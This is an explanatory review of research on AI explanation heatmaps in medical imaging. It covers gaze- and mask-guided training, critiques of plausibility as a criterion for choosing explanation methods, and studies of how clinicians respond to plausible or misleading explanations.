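*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to grade lung disease from 0 to 3 on chest X-rays, using data on where radiologists had looked. Five radiologists and three residents had read the same 80 X-rays up to nine times each while an eye-tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers darkened the parts of each X-ray that the reader had not looked at, trained networks on the darkened images, and then retrained only the final layers on the original images.

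They tested seven network designs on 2,897 X-rays from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. They then tested the same networks, without further training, on two outside collections, where the task was only to separate normal from abnormal images. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, compared with networks trained without gaze.

| Whose gaze | F1, Emory | AUC, first outside collection | AUC, second outside collection |
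|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (average of eight) | +1.87 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three residents | +5.85 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | +5.39 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| Four radiologists and a resident | +5.33 | +2.39 | −0.58 |
| All eight | +7.47 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

Gaze from every group of readers helped at Emory and on the first outside collection (SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA). On the second (MIMIC-Eye), the only statistically significant change in the table is a decline when a single reader's gaze was used. How much a radiologist's gaze helped at Emory also did not reliably predict how much it helped elsewhere. The radiologist whose gaze helped most at Emory ranked last of the eight on both outside collections.

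As Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of gaze, because training updated only the final layers of the networks without gaze data but all layers of the others. The small gains from using one reader's gaze suggest that extra training alone isn't enough, but those networks were also trained on far fewer images than the ones that used a group's gaze. Darkening random parts of the X-rays would be a better control.

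A model can keep its expert-like focus on data from another hospital even when its performance drops. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested IAIA-BL, a model trained with detailed annotations by a radiologist at Duke University, on mammography data from two other sources. Its heatmaps stayed tightly on the lesion, while those of two comparison models did not. But at both sites it got clearly worse at classifying the edge of a mass, and its cancer predictions and explanations depend on that classification.

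The model's predictions of malignancy were also less accurate at Emory, as were the comparison models', but the size of the drop is uncertain because the Emory data covered only 56 patients. Part of the problem may be that several radiologists labeled the Emory images, while one labeled all of Duke's. A heatmap that stayed on the lesion would not have shown that accuracy had dropped.

Other recent studies give clearer evidence that training on masks improves overlap than that it improves diagnosis. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to minimize the average heat outside a marked region minus the average heat inside it. On breast ultrasound images, average IoU was 34% to 43%, depending on the network, compared with below 3% for a competing approach that took its regions from a general-purpose image model instead of human-checked masks.

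They also report that their measure of faithfulness improved by more than 35% over recent work, so overlap and faithfulness can sometimes improve together. They split each dataset into training and test images, and accuracy was "improved or comparable" across all of them. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) likewise found that guidance consistently improved overlap with annotations of chest findings or other abnormalities, but its effect on classification was smaller and depended on the network design.

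The choice of mask limits what this training can achieve. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to tell a classifier's heatmaps from lung masks, and trained the classifier to produce heatmaps that the second network would misclassify as masks. This discourages reliance on text and borders. But because the masks cover the whole lungs, the training doesn't reward the classifier for finding the diseased part, and a shortcut inside the lungs, such as the overall brightness of a hospital's images, could remain. One of the study's measures of success, how much heat falls outside the mask, is almost what the training rewards. An independent test would change the borders and check whether the diagnosis changes.

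### Choosing the explanation that looks best

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Weina Jin and colleagues examine the other choice, in which developers keep the same classifier and pick the explanation method that experts find most convincing. They used 16 attribution methods to explain a classifier that classified brain tumors on MRI as high or low grade. They trained five versions of the classifier and tested each on the same 74 scans, so each method had 370 predictions to explain.

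They scored plausibility as the share of highlighted features that fell inside the annotated tumor. They counted an explanation as misleading if its plausibility was high, the classifier gave the correct grade a low probability, and the gap between the two exceeded a set cutoff. Methods with higher average plausibility also tended to have a larger share of misleading explanations, and the rank correlation across the 16 methods was high.

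A method that makes heatmaps look better usually does so whether or not the classifier's answer is right. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. Method A gives a plausible heatmap for 40% of both right and wrong answers, and Method B does so for 80% of both. Method C gives one for 80% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones.

| Method | Right answers with a plausible heatmap | Wrong answers with a plausible heatmap | Share of plausible heatmaps that accompany a wrong answer |
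|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 | 40 | 10% |
| B | 720 | 80 | 10% |
| C | 720 | 30 | 4% |

Replacing method A with method B doubles the number of misleading explanations without adding any wrong answers. With either method, a doctor can't learn from a plausible heatmap whether the answer is right, because 10% of answers with plausible heatmaps are wrong, the same share as among all answers. Only method C gives the doctor useful information, but a developer who compared average plausibility would rank it below B (75% against 80%).

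The correlation across the 16 methods is partly built into the definition, since an explanation has to be plausible to count as misleading. The analysis also found that real methods behaved more like A and B than like C. This is unsurprising for this task, because the tumor is the right place to look for both grades. A heatmap can cover the tumor perfectly, and may even be faithful, when the classifier gets the grade wrong.

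The 16 methods also differed in faithfulness, which could have affected the result. Five of the more faithful ones showed the same tendency, but five are too few for a reliable test.

If developers can also train the explanation method itself, they can make its explanations much more plausible. Weina Jin and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which 47 law students saw explanations of an unfair model for bail decisions. The explanations hid the model's unfair features, and the students trusted the model more.

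### How doctors respond to plausible explanations

Misleading explanations are dangerous only if they influence people. To test whether they do, Weina Jin's team reanalyzed data from 35 neurosurgeons who each graded 25 brain MRIs. For each scan, the surgeon gave an initial grade, saw the AI's grade with a heatmap, and gave a final grade. The surgeons also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgment. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the AI and 3.82 for the 95 that disagreed.

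The difference is large and remained after the researchers adjusted for how easy each scan was, but it doesn't show that convincing heatmaps changed the surgeons' minds. With only two possible grades, many surgeons would have agreed with the AI without seeing a heatmap, and the researchers couldn't separate these decisions from those in which the surgeon accepted the AI's advice. A surgeon who already agrees with the AI may also rate its heatmap more generously. The statistical test also treated decisions as independent, although each surgeon and each scan contributed many of them.

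A cleaner analysis would include only the scans on which the surgeon initially disagreed with the AI. A better experiment would show the same AI answer with either a plausible or an implausible heatmap, assigned at random.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations designed to resemble those of dermatologists. The study had 116 dermatologists diagnose skin lesions first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation. Compared with the AI's diagnosis alone, adding the explanation raised the dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the AI but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The added confidence is a problem if it makes doctors less likely to question a wrong diagnosis.

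*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized study with 457 clinicians. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions in the study came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

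| AI advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The explanations were heatmaps on the patients' X-rays, and for the biased models they highlighted irrelevant features. This should have made the clinicians doubt the AI, but the 2.2-point difference the heatmaps made in accuracy was not statistically significant. Many clinicians followed the AI even though the explanations looked wrong. Heatmaps therefore help experts catch shortcuts only if the experts know what to look for and act on it.

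Radiographers had a similar problem with a much weaker AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. They saw each image by itself, then with a heatmap, then with the AI's diagnosis and confidence. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong or when students read X-rays that showed an abnormality.

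The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Twelve of the 21 were normal, so a radiographer who always answered "normal" would have done equally well. Trust in the AI fell during the study, as it should have. Each person saw only three examinations, and the feedback always came in the same order, so the study can't show whether more convincing heatmaps would have done more harm.

### When a doctor and an AI can outperform either one

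Weina Jin and colleagues also prove that a doctor and an AI together can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone if the plausibility of the AI's explanation is unrelated to whether the AI is right. In their simplified setting, the doctor either accepts the AI's answer or ignores it and decides independently, and the explanation's plausibility determines how likely the doctor is to accept.

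Write A for the AI's accuracy and h for the doctor's. The doctor accepts a share r of the AI's right answers and a share w of its wrong ones. If the doctor is equally accurate on both kinds of case, then:

team accuracy = A × r + h × (1 − A × r − (1 − A) × w)

The first part counts the AI's right answers that the doctor accepts. The second is the doctor's accuracy on the cases where they ignore it.

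Suppose A is 0.90 and h is 0.80. If explanations are equally plausible for right and wrong answers, r and w are the same. If both are 0.80, team accuracy is 0.72 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.88, which is worse than the AI alone. More convincing explanations raise both toward 1, at which point team accuracy is 0.90 and the doctor contributes nothing. But if the doctor accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, team accuracy is 0.855 + 0.80 × 0.105, or about 0.94.

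The theorem's assumptions may not hold for real doctors. A doctor can reject a diagnosis because of something in the patient's history, however good the heatmap looks, and can also combine the AI's advice with their own view. But doctors tend to struggle with some of the same scans as the AI, so the 0.94 is optimistic. The theorem is best read as a warning that if developers only make explanations more persuasive, the best they can hope for in this setting is that the doctor copies the AI.

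### The dispute over plausibility as a goal

Weina Jin and colleagues argue against using plausibility to judge explanation methods, because an explanation should show the model's own decision process. They compare an explanation method to a telescope or an MRI scanner, which should show what is there whether or not the viewer expects it. An expert's outline is a sensible target for a model that looks for tumors, but not for an explanation of that model's decisions. They also compare explanations to statistical tests. A test designed to come out positive would not help a doctor decide whether to trust a diagnosis.

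They object only to choosing or tuning the explanation method for plausibility, and accept that training a model for plausibility may help it learn better features.

Experts can't check an explanation they don't understand. This was part of the argument for the T-FIX criteria, and it is a good reason to express explanations in terms that experts use, since a radiologist can't use a list of ten thousand pixel weights, even a faithful one. But it isn't a reason to prefer explanations that say what experts would say, because an explanation can use familiar terms and still disagree with the expert. In one of Weina Jin and colleagues' examples, a classifier identifies a bee partly from the flower it is sitting on. A heatmap over the flower is confusing by itself. With a caption naming the flower, anyone can understand what the classifier did and see that it was a bad reason, yet an overlap score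 would penalize that explanation.

Selecting explanation methods for their agreement with experts would also tend to discard a method that revealed a model's reliance on a shortcut, such as the letter L in the corner of an X-ray.

The case is weaker on trust. Weina Jin's team argues that plausible explanations make doctors trust individual answers but eventually damage their trust in the whole system, because a wrong answer with a convincing explanation feels like a betrayal. That may well happen, but the argument draws on general theories of trust, and the neurosurgeon data cover only individual answers.

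### Making plausibility track correctness

A second reply is that plausibility would be useful if it were higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as with Method C. Weina Jin and colleagues themselves propose replacing average plausibility with its correlation with whatever the user wants to know, such as whether the answer is correct. In their earlier work on brain tumor grading, the plausibility of 16 methods had correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with the probability the model gave to the correct grade. They also report no statistically significant difference in plausibility between correct and incorrect predictions on two medical tasks.

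A correlation found at one hospital may not hold at the next. The error detector that Chapagai and colleagues tested had learned from the NIH data to treat chest-centered heatmaps from DenseNet-121 as a slight sign of error, after allowing for the classifier's confidence. In Hanoi, such heatmaps were a sign of correctness, so using them made the detector perform worse there. The relationship changed in the same direction with two other attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, so the reversal wasn't specific to Grad-CAM. Much of it probably came from differences in which findings the classifier reported at each hospital and how often each was wrong. Some apparent errors in the NIH data may also have been real findings, because the labels came from software that searched reports.

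In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centered heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by heatmap slightly raised the share of false findings, from 63.6% to 64.8%. A hospital that wants to use heatmap plausibility as a warning sign would have to test it on its own labeled cases, and Chapagai's team suggests using those cases to adjust the classifier's cutoffs and confidence scores instead.

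Tuning explanations to track correctness could also teach a method to produce messy heatmaps whenever the classifier is unsure and tidy ones whenever it is confident, regardless of what the classifier used to make its prediction. Doctors might then mistake a confidence score for the reason behind the prediction. Developers would still need a separate test of faithfulness, which Weina Jin's team treats as a minimum requirement.

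Developers could also make misleading explanations easier to recognize. The same team suggests telling users how often such explanations occur, much like an error rate, and showing the second most likely answer with its own explanation. If the heatmaps for "high grade" and "low grade" both cover the tumor, a neurosurgeon can see that they give no reason to prefer either grade. The team leaves it to future studies to test whether this helps doctors catch more of the AI's mistakes.
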